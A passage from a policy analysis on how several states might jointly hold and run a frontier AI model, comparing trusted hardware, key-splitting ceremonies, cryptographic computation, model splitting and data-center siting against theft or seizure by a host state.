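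Before releasing their shares, the keyholders would ask the machine for an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running. The protected area creates a new public and private key pair. The chip then signs a statement containing the public key and a digital fingerprint of the software. Each keyholder checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program the members approved, and encrypts its share with the public key. Only the protected area has the private key, so an operator who intercepts the share can't read it.

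Members would still have to inspect the program carefully, because a valid attestation would confirm only that the machine was running that program, even if it contained a hidden way to export the weights. They would also want the program to shut down regularly and ask for new shares, because otherwise a state that changed its mind after the first release could not withdraw its consent.

It is unclear whether this can work yet for the largest models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers trusted hardware viable for smaller models, but notes that most implementations still rely on ordinary processors, and that frontier models need the protection to cover AI chips as well. Nvidia has offered such protection since its Hopper generation of chips, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the underlying system as complex and proprietary, with few detailed specifications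 for outside researchers to examine, so keyholders would have to trust much of it without being able to check it.

Attestation also doesn't reliably establish which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. A keyholder could check a legitimate server and still send its share of the key to the compromised one.

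A related gap concerns who controls the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who builds systems on trusted hardware, explains that chipmakers provide proof of what a chip is running, but not of who has the chip or whether anyone has tampered with it. The author could run Google's published startup software in a basement and produce an attestation that looked just like one from a Google data center. Intel has published a standard that would let data center operators vouch for particular chips, but at the time of writing the tools for it had not shipped.

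The chipmaker also has power outside the quorum. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they sell. If so, a government that could compel both the chipmaker and the data center operator might get access to the weights without any keyholder's consent. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so depending on them would be awkward for a plan partly meant to restrain the United States.

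### Cheap attacks by someone in the room

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest trusted hardware from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that it requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing under $1,000. The attack exposed keys for signing attestations, and the researchers used these keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. An attacker with a forged attestation could trick keyholders into sending their shares to an unprotected machine, even if they followed every step correctly.

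The manufacturers don't promise to stop this kind of attack. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope for its product and that it planned no mitigations. Intel likewise excluded them from its guarantees in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier objects that this hardware is meant to resist someone with physical access.

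Part of the disagreement comes from how the technology has changed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from protecting small programs on PC-type hardware to protecting whole virtual machines on servers. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, manufacturers have favoured designs that barely slow the computer down over designs that better resist physical attacks. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the building.

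For many customers that is reasonable. The essay on attestation points out that Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and that a stranger couldn't simply walk in with the equipment. But shared custody is meant to work even if the operator, or the state where the data center stands, turns against the other members, in which case the guards would be working for the attacker.

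Running the model in several countries wouldn't solve this. As the essay explains, extra operators help detect tampering, because an honest one can notice when another's results differ. But they make secrets less safe, as the licensed national copies in Belfield's plan would.

Researchers have continued to find weaknesses. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another low-cost physical attack that affects Intel and AMD hardware and can forge attestations on Intel's. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reports two attacks by which a malicious cloud operator could expose data in AMD's protected machines, one of which also allowed forged attestations. Trusted hardware still makes casual theft harder, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a determined host government.

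### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged these addresses, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, uses this key in public ceremonies about four times a year.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven keyholders to take part in activating the device that contains the key. Restoring the key from backup might require shares from five of seven other keyholders, using secret sharing of the kind Shamir described. No keyholder may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 keyholders from 17 countries, including China and the United States. They are respected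 technical experts and don't represent their governments.

The safeguards also require staff in several other roles, such as the people who can open the safes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020), a statement of the operator's practices, puts the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million if 5% of the people involved are dishonest. With the three-of-seven rule alone, the chance would be about 0.4%, so most of the protection comes from the additional roles. But the estimate assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and many of them work for the same organisation.

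Two incidents in 2020 tested the system. In February, a safe failed to open the day before a ceremony. Drilling it open took about 20 hours and delayed the ceremony by four days (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). Then the pandemic kept the keyholders from travelling to the April ceremony. Four of them sent their credentials to surrogates in Los Angeles, who were ICANN staff according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The keyholders watched and took part remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to avoid holding another ceremony that year.

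This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, and ICANN did it openly and with its board's approval. But it also showed that the quorum was enforced partly by procedure. ICANN staff explained in an April 2020 presentation to the RIPE community of network operators that the keyholders' smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the facility, and each keyholder takes home only a metal key to a box. Davies notes that staff had already drilled open the boxes of two keyholders who had resigned, and that the facilities could operate in a disaster without the minimum number of keyholders. States sharing an AI model would have to decide beforehand whether to allow a similar emergency procedure. It could keep them from losing access to the model, but it might also let whoever ran the site declare an emergency and bypass them.

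The root key is also much easier to protect than a running model. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the key is kept in a device that never connects to a network, is switched on only under strict controls, and can destroy the key if it detects tampering. A frontier model would need to run continuously on many chips and answer requests from outside.

The consequences of theft differ too. Davies explains that ICANN's system is designed mainly to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key that it knows someone has accessed. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN has since switched to a new key, as planned, on 11 October 2026, although it was looking into reports of problems on some systems. Replacing the key to a model would not protect readable weights that someone had already copied.

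ICANN's key ceremonies are good evidence that people from many countries can operate a quorum for years, but weaker evidence that rival governments could, because those governments would have far more to gain from breaking the rules. Both of ICANN's key facilities are in the United States, in California and Virginia, so the arrangement has never depended on dividing physical control between countries.

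### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered their installation on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Some of those weapons were kept at allied bases for allied crews to use. An ally could supply the aircraft and help guard the base, but its crew needed a code from the American chain of command to arm the weapon.

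These locks show that a state can station a dangerous technology on foreign territory for decades and keep the authority to use it. A data center host in a custody arrangement would be in a somewhat similar position, with the equipment on its soil but no right to use the model alone. However, the codes leave that authority with one government. An ally can refuse to fly its own aircraft, but it has no share of the code and can't stop the United States from using other nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are therefore evidence that one state can keep control remotely, but they provide little evidence about whether several states could share control.

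Protecting a bomb with a lock is also easier in some respects than protecting a model's weights with encryption. The owner of a stolen bomb can notice that it is missing and try to recover it before the thief gets past the lock, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a model's weights. Encryption has one advantage in storage, since a thief can extract nuclear material from a locked bomb but can do nothing useful with encrypted weights alone. However, a bomb can deter an enemy while it stays locked, whereas a model is useless until it is unlocked.

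## Splitting the model so that no party holds all of it

Unlocking a model with a split key still leaves readable weights on the machine that runs it. Other methods run the model without any single machine ever holding all of its readable weights. Cryptographic methods can give strong guarantees but are extremely slow. Dividing the model's layers among the parties is much faster, but each party can read its own layers, so the protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing ones.

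### Calculating with shares

In secure multiparty computation, each party holds a share of every number and calculates with its shares. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) runs a language model this way, dividing both the weights and the user's prompt among three parties. It splits each number into three random pieces that add up to it and gives each party two of them.

Suppose a weight is 3, the input is 5, and the parties again work modulo 17. The weight's pieces might be 7, 4 and 9, which add up to 20, or 3. The input's pieces might be 2, 6 and 14, which add up to 22, or 5. Party A gets the first and second piece of each number, Party B the second and third, and Party C the third and first. To add two shared numbers, each party simply adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the parties need all nine products of a weight piece and an input piece. For each product, at least one party has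 both pieces, so they can divide the work:

- Party A: 7×2 + 4×2 + 7×6 = 64, which leaves 13
- Party B: 4×6 + 9×6 + 4×14 = 134, which leaves 15
- Party C: 9×14 + 7×14 + 9×2 = 242, which leaves 4

These results add up to 32, which leaves 15, the correct answer. Each party then disguises its result with a random number and sends the disguised result to a neighbour. The three random numbers are chosen so that they cancel out. Each party again has two of the three pieces and can go on to the next calculation, and no party has seen the 3, the 5 or the 15.

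A large language model needs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). It also uses curved functions that additions and multiplications can't reproduce exactly, and these are especially slow to compute. Dong and colleagues replaced one of these functions with a few short polynomials, which introduced an error of at most about 0.014. Their system took about five minutes per token on LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 40 hours.

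The guarantee holds if at most one of the three parties is corrupt and all three follow the protocol. Any two states could pool their pieces and steal the whole model, and any one could stop the service, because normal use requires all three. Assuming that rival governments would follow the protocol is also optimistic. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems for running language models and similar networks, and only four were designed for parties that violate the protocol.

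Newer systems are faster, but Das and colleagues find that the largest model anyone has run this way has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while leading commercial models have more than a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-weight model would need minutes to hours of computing per token. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) makes calculations between two servers 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA, the system that reached 13 billion. That speedup is useful but far too small to close the gap. Trends are also hard to measure because the systems differ in hardware, security assumptions and which overheads they count. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues judged only one directly comparable.

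### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine calculate on numbers it can't read. In the usual arrangement, described in *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a user encrypts a prompt, a server runs the model on it, and only the user can decrypt the result. The common scheme can only add encrypted numbers, multiply them and shift their positions, so programmers have to approximate everything else with polynomials. An encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times before it needs a computationally intensive refresh, known as bootstrapping. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, would also need 112 terabytes of memory, although Jayashankar and colleagues found a way to compress this more than a hundredfold.

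Reported speeds depend greatly on which part of the job the researchers measured. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, explain that a language model reads all the tokens of a prompt together but generates its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The fastest results are for reading:

- Jayashankar and colleagues needed 43 seconds for Llama-3-8B to read an encrypted prompt.
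- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed between 21.6 and 41.2 seconds for a 128-token prompt, depending on which type of AI chip they used. Each system had eight chips.

Neither figure includes generating an answer. Yu and colleagues estimate that this would take 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one chip, based on timing the model's components separately. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can stay offline until the answer is complete. The system took 544 seconds (about 9 minutes) per token on GPT-2 small, a far smaller model than Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, the paper's formula gives about 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone.

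### Hiding the prompt or hiding the weights

Most of this research aims to protect users from the company that runs the model. In the systems built by Jayashankar and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, the server holds readable weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both the prompt and the model, but they define protecting the model as hiding the server's weights from the user. Such a system could keep users' questions secret from the company, but the company would still have the whole model and could turn it off.

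Custody requires hiding the weights from the server as well. Martic and colleagues describe how homomorphic encryption could do this. The parties would encrypt the weights and split the key, and a data center would run the model without being able to read it. The answers would also be encrypted, so the keyholders could decide whether to decrypt each one. This would give them much finer control than unlocking the model once and letting it run.

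It would probably also be slower than the systems above. After the first layer, nearly every multiplication by a weight would involve two encrypted numbers instead of an encrypted number and an ordinary one, which takes an extra step. The compression that Jayashankar and colleagues use would probably not work, because it relies on regularities in unencrypted weights. PUMA is closer to what shared custody requires, because none of its three computing parties can read the weights alone. However, someone still has to have a complete model at the start to share out among them.

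States that only use a model can't impose any of this on its provider. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

### Dividing the layers

In the example that Martic and colleagues give of model splitting, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds all the others. They train the model together in five steps, which they repeat for each batch of examples:

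1. Alice runs the examples through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, measures the error, adjusts his weights and calculates the correction for Alice's layer.
4. He sends this correction to Alice.
5. Alice adjusts her weights.

Using the trained model requires only the forward half of this process. Either party can withdraw consent by not answering, and the withdrawal takes effect at once. If they divide the model before training begins, nobody ever has a complete copy, so there is no readable original to erase.

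But Bob might be able to replace Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem and assume that the attacker has all the training data and everything except the missing weights. They define its hardness as the cost of retraining relative to the original training:

hardness(α) = inf E[ C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α) ]

Here α is the share of the original improvement that the attacker wants to recover, from 0 for an untrained model to 1 for full performance, and ℓ_α is the corresponding error level. C is the number of steps the original training took to reach that level, and C′ is the number the attacker needs. E is the average over repeated runs, and "inf" means the lowest value over all available retraining methods. If the original training took 100,000 steps and the attacker needs 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. A hardness of 1 means that having the other layers didn't help the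 attacker.

To estimate it, Martic and colleagues trained models, reset one part to random values and retrained them. Two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took much less training, especially for ResNet50. ResNet50 has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and tend to spread what the model has learned over many layers. Today's language models also have skip connections, so they may be relatively easy to complete too.

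Models that played Atari games or moved through the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab were harder to complete. A model with a missing layer plays badly, so it no longer produces the good examples it needs to learn from. Retraining one of the Atari models became much easier when the researchers let it use stored records of its earlier games. States that divided a model would therefore have to guard records of its activity as well as its weights.

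Withholding a larger part of a model doesn't necessarily make it harder to complete. Martic and colleagues built versions of AlexNet that differed about tenfold in their number of weights and found no significant difference in how hard they were to complete. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more. The researchers also expect a model to be easy to complete if each party holds some of the weights in every layer, because a common training technique already teaches networks to work with random parts missing.

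The 40% figure is an upper bound on an attacker's cost. That cost is defined by the cheapest possible method, but the researchers tried only four. They think much faster methods probably exist, which could reduce the cost substantially. Even 40% might not deter a government. If a leading training run costs $6.6 billion in 2028, as the bridge-power blueprint projects, completing the model would cost at most 40% of that, or about $2.6 billion.

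### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief could also collect the layers one by one. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed that many participants could contribute computing power to train a model over the internet and earn partial ownership in return. This works commercially only if nobody can take the model and run it elsewhere. But an attacker could join, copy one part, leave, and rejoin under another name to copy the next, until they had the whole model.

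*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes regularly changing the parts so that a thief can't combine old ones with new ones. Suppose the first participant's part multiplies its input by 6 and the second's multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The participants choose a random number, say 10. The first multiplies its weight by 10 to get 60, and the second divides its weight by 10 to get 0.5, so together they still multiply by 30. But a thief who took the 6 before the change and the 0.5 after it would have parts that multiply by only 3.

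In a real model, the random number is a matrix, a large grid of numbers, and the other participant uses its inverse. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns. The participants erase the matrix after each change, so a thief with parts from different times would have to work out the combined effect of all the changes in between. Someone who was present for a single change could undo it, so new participants must wait two rounds before joining.

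The method barely slows the model down. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and at sufficient numerical precision the models performed practically the same as before. With a change every 30 seconds, running Llama took about 3% longer and used 10% more chip memory. The method added 1.6% to training time in tests with three sizes of GPT-2.

They then attacked the model by joining Llama layers from different times and retraining the result. At first, the joined model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a fixed level of performance took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. This is better protection than the 40% in the 2018 experiments, but the models and targets were different, and this figure also depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

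If the same prompt passes through the model at both times, a thief who records the numbers passing between the parts can often calculate the missing matrix with almost no effort. Long and colleagues argue that this attack is impractical and easy to prevent. States would need to check that claim carefully, because a thief might also be an ordinary user who could submit the same prompt twice. Das and colleagues report that researchers have recently recovered weights from schemes that hide them by shuffling instead of cryptography. Those schemes differ from this one, but the fact that they were broken is a reason not to trust this one until outsiders have tried to break it.

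### Whether this works for a handful of states

The method's security depends on every attacker having a small share of the computing power. For a model with skip connections, Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a complete, compatible set as:

P ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)^S

T is the number of rounds, p is the attacker's share of the computing power, R is the number of copies of each part, and S is the number of parts. The factor of 3 accounts for a participant's ability to undo a single change and so combine parts from three consecutive rounds. The chance stays small if 3pR is below about 0.2, and the intended case is an attacker with at most 1% of the computing power.

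Nine equal states would have 11% each, which makes 3pR at least 0.33. The group would need at least 16 equal members to bring 3pR below 0.2, even with only one copy of each part and no collusion. Suppose nine states divide a model into nine parts and reassign them at random every 30 seconds. Any one state would have an even chance of collecting the whole model within about 13 days, according to a more exact version of the formula.

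The real shares would also be very unequal. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 93% of the G7's AI computing power in October 2025. The group could limit each member to an equal share, but that would leave most American chips unused.

States know who the other members are, so each could always keep the same layers instead of being randomly reassigned. No state could then collect the model by rejoining under another name. The regular changes would still help against a thief who broke into different states at different times, much as replacing the shares of a key does. They would not help against colluding states, which could combine their parts from the same moment.

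Assigning fixed layers to each state also makes it awkward to let a quorum run the model. If each of nine states holds a different ninth of the model, all nine must take part to run it. For any six to run it, at least four states must hold each layer, since otherwise some group of six would lack it. The average state would then hold at least four-ninths of the model, and two states could hold as much as eight-ninths between them. With a split key and the same quorum, even five states together would learn nothing.

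More copies also make the model harder to stop. Long's "No-Off Problem" is that no single participant can halt a collectively trained model, although Long argues that the openness of such a network would reduce the overall risk. With four copies of each layer, the four states holding any one layer could still stop the model by withdrawing together. Inspectors could test only the running model and whatever parts the members showed them, because Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents anyone from examining the complete weights for safety problems.

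The evidence is better on speed than on security. Long and colleagues simulated their method on a single machine, so they didn't measure delays between countries. But they cite an earlier system that ran a model with 70 billion weights across many participants' computers at up to six tokens per second. That system had no protection against theft. States could also run their layers on trusted hardware, which would make it harder for each state to read even its own part. The hardware would still have the same weaknesses, but an attacker would have to exploit them in several countries.

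| Method | Protection of the weights | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | In PUMA, one party learns nothing, but any two of the three can reconstruct the model | About 5 minutes per token in PUMA | 7 billion weights in PUMA; 13 billion in SIGMA |
| Homomorphic encryption, as tested on Llama-3-8B | None from the server, which can read them; the encryption hides the prompt | About 1.6 minutes per generated token | 8 billion weights |
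| Model splitting | Each party lacks some layers; replacing one cost at most about 40% of the original training in image models | Little extra computation, plus network delays | Small image and game models |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Parts from different times don't fit together; retraining took at least 60% of the tokens in the attacks tried | 3% more time to run and 1.6% more to train, in simulation | About 1 billion weights when running; about 1.5 billion in training |

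## Where the data centers stand and what a host state could seize

Several states can divide a model's key or its layers among themselves, but the chips that run it are always on some state's territory. Only the host state has police and soldiers nearby. The choice of site therefore determines which state could break the agreement by force and what it would gain.

### What a host can take

A host that sent police into a data center could get hold of:

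- the building, with its transformers, generators and cooling equipment
- the chips, although some are easier to carry off than others. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal
- the electricity supply and network connections, which a host can usually cut without entering the site
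- the staff, whom it can detain, or order under local law to cooperate
- the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key
- the readable weights, if the model is running at the time

The readable weights matter most, because the host could keep a copy even if it later returned everything else. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer in 27 minutes.

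The other members can still withhold their key shares, without which a machine that has stopped can't start the model again. If they have divided the model, they can refuse to run their own layers. They can also stop sending new versions, security fixes and replacement chips. If they keep encrypted backups at home, they won't lose the model when they lose the site. However, the host could still run any open-weight model on the seized chips.

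A government may not need force to seize data center capacity if its law allows requisition. A Russian decree of 2 November requires owners of private data centers to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the authorities have a 24-hour window to requisition it. The digital ministry then proposed making operators cut off some customers to free up that capacity (Meduza, *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect ‘non-priority clients’*, 2026).

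On 7 December another decree allowed the state to take temporary control of data centers whose owners don't comply. Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) adds that temporary control in Russia often leads to nationalization, but describes no case of the state using the new power on a data center.

Russia is at war, so its decrees may be a poor guide to how a host at peace would behave. But democracies have emergency powers too. In September 2025 the Netherlands, one of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, used a 1952 law to give its government the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. The government suspended the order in November.

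### A seizure hour by hour

What a host gains from a seizure depends heavily on how the members have arranged the sites. Suppose nine states hold the key, any six can unlock the model, and the model runs on trusted hardware under a lease that a quorum must renew every six hours. If the lease lapses, the machines erase the key and the readable weights. The times below are illustrative, since no state has seized a frontier model.

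**One site.** At hour 0, police enter and cut the network links, and users everywhere lose access. The other members notice at once but can't tell a raid from a broken cable. By hour 1 they have phoned the site, got no answer and agreed not to renew the lease. Cutting the cable doesn't help the host, because the members don't need to send a signal to withhold renewal.

But the readable weights stay in memory until hour 6. The host's technicians have to get past the hardware's protection before the lease runs out, while keeping the power on so that the weights aren't lost. They could practise for months beforehand on identical machines, and they would have more time if they could slow or reset the clock that times the lease.

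If the technicians fail, the host has a large cluster and an encrypted file, while the other members have a key and a backup but no chips to run the model on, and finding enough could take months. If the technicians succeed, the host is the only state that can run the model. A single site is therefore the worst design if the host seizes the data center.

**Several sites with full copies.** Suppose five of the nine states each run the whole model on a fifth of the chips. When one host seizes its site at hour 0, the service loses 20% of its capacity, and the other sites take over as much of the traffic as they can. By hour 1 the members have renewed the lease at those four sites and refused it at the seized one. Even if the host extracts the weights by hour 6, the other members still have the same model and four times as many chips as the host.

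Under this design, a host would gain much less from an open seizure, but the weights would be easier to steal. If each site has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of five sites leaks them in a given year is about 10%. A host might also copy the weights secretly instead of seizing them openly, and continue to take part in the custody arrangement.

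If the five states each hold a fifth of the layers at separate sites, the seizure stops the whole model at hour 0 for everyone, including the host. By hour 1, the host can read at most a fifth of the weights. The other states can unlock a backup of the missing layers and load it onto spare machines, perhaps the same day if those machines are ready. The host would have to replace the other four-fifths by retraining. The experiments on small models suggest that this could mean repeating a large part of the original training, but no one has tried it with so much of a frontier model missing.

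A host state would gain little by seizing one part, but it could cause an outage whenever it wanted. Spare chips would limit the damage, but they are expensive to leave idle and must also be located in some state's territory.

### The plan for atomic energy in 1946

American officials faced a similar problem after the Second World War. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal how to control atomic energy internationally. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that could make material for bombs.

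Those plants would still stand in particular countries. The report concedes that the Authority could not defend them against the host's army, and that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". Its solution has three parts:

1. The Authority's charter would fix where the plants and stockpiles went, so as to maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.
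2. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build such plants, any other operation would be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.
3. The warning would come early. The Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, unsuitable for bombs. The report estimates that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war.

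The United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but states never adopted it. The siting rule, though carefully argued, therefore has no record of success or failure.

A large cluster of AI chips is fairly similar to an atomic plant in that it is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. If the members spread the chips evenly across the host states, no host could get most of them by seizing its own site.

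A rival that gets a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, because the weights are as easy to copy as written knowledge but contain the results of the whole programme that produced them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* distinguishes two sources of the American atomic monopoly, knowledge and physical facilities. It says that revealing the theory might save a rival a year or so, or make no significant difference, because building weapons would still take a major programme lasting many years.

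A host that seizes a site with a running model has the weights and the chips in the same building, and if it can read the weights, it can use the model that day. This removes most of the delay that the 1946 plan relied on. The lease is meant to restore that delay, and keeping few readable copies of the weights is the nearest equivalent to keeping stockpiles small. There is no good equivalent to making the material unsuitable for bombs, because a host could fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

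This warning carries over only partly to AI. A police raid on a shared data center would warn the other members as clearly as a raid on a uranium plant. But a host can copy weights without a raid, and the other members may never find out. Keeping full copies of the weights in many countries would preserve the strategic balance but make theft easier. The 1946 rule is therefore a better guide to placing chips than to placing readable weights.

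### Half the chips in the United States

Intelsat for AGI would put 50% of the project's chips in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. MacAskill says this would make the United States more willing to join, and that the country generally has cheaper electricity and more room to expand the supply than the other likely founders.

This is far from the balance the 1946 report proposed. If the eight other founders shared the remaining half equally, each would host about 6%, and they could match the United States only if all eight stayed on the same side. The report did reassure Americans that at least the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, leaving the country well placed if the plan broke down. Under the plan, though, that advantage would disappear over time. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due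 within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, however, whoever controlled the chips might already have made the most important decisions about AGI.

To guard against the United States taking over its half of the data centers, MacAskill would divide the encrypted weights and equip the centers with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding states could access. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal repeats the 50% rule but mentions neither safeguard, so a lot would depend on later negotiations.

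The proposal also doesn't explain what a kill switch would do. It might stop the model and erase the key, in which case a quorum could restart the model from a backup. It might instead damage the chips, which would stop the host from using them for anything else but could cost billions of dollars if someone triggered the switch by mistake. If the switch needs a signal from abroad, the host can block it by cutting the cable first. A lease avoids this by stopping the model when approval fails to arrive, but an ordinary network fault can then stop the model as well.

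The number of leaders who must act also matters. If any one founder could shut down every site, a single hacked, blackmailed or mistaken government could take the model away from everyone. If each of the nine founders had an independent 2% chance per year of triggering the switch wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring any two founders to act would lower it to about 1.3%.

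Requiring two governments to press the kill switch would probably weaken the protection only slightly. If the United States took control of the data centers, which is the case that worries MacAskill, eight other governments would have a reason to press it. Requiring three might be safer still, provided the leaders could reach each other within minutes. But no kill switch would help against a host that had already copied the weights and had chips elsewhere.

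### More than one government's law

Several states can have a legal claim on the same data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the host state can claim authority over its territory, while the state where the operating company has its headquarters can claim authority over the company. The users' home state may also have a claim. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad.

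To estimate how often this matters, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, because they tended to run the larger ones. An outside estimate put 54% of the world's computing capacity in the United States itself. Taking investment value as a stand-in for capacity, the American government might therefore have a legal claim over:

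0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76% of the world's capacity

This figure is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are probably under-counted, and the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, it suggests a problem for Intelsat for AGI. If American companies ran 48% of the foreign half of its chips, the United States would have a claim over about 74% of the total. If the contractor were American and ran every site, that claim would cover all the chips.

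Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on whether a government can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates and what the host state and the operator's home state have agreed. If Washington ordered an American operator to copy the weights at a Dutch site, Dutch police could try to stop it. If the Dutch government gave the order, the operator might refuse and warn the others. A foreign operator can therefore check the host's power, but it also gives a second government a way to interfere.

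The payments network SWIFT had this problem after the attacks of September 2001. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but it stored copies of its messages in the United States, and the US Treasury used subpoenas to get them. SWIFT later kept messages between European countries in Europe and opened a center in Switzerland. Moving the data gave Europeans a say in American access but didn't end it. In 2010 the European Union agreed to let the Treasury keep requesting such data under set conditions.

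A Brookings paper identifies four risks for the United States in building frontier data centers abroad: theft, foreign legal powers, dependence on the host and physical attack. It notes that even close allies have their own laws and intelligence services. A host could also use a large data center as leverage in a dispute, because moving one is expensive. The paper is the first in a planned series and doesn't yet estimate how likely these risks are.

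Brookings asks which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than concluding that the United States should keep everything at home. Users get faster answers when a model runs near them, while training can take place almost anywhere. This is a problem for shared custody, because the sites most useful to members would also have readable weights in memory all day.

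After the shutdown of Fable 5, the other members could draw up much the same list of risks about sites in the United States.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

The clearest recent evidence of physical risk to data centers is from 1 March, when Iranian drones damaged three that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

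Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing a region into several zones, so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't affect the others. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this protection failed in Bahrain in April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the affected sites remained offline. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

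TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports a further claim from July, in which the Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the hub with cruise missiles. In statements Markovic quotes, AWS confirms that the region's data is lost but not that a missile strike caused the loss.

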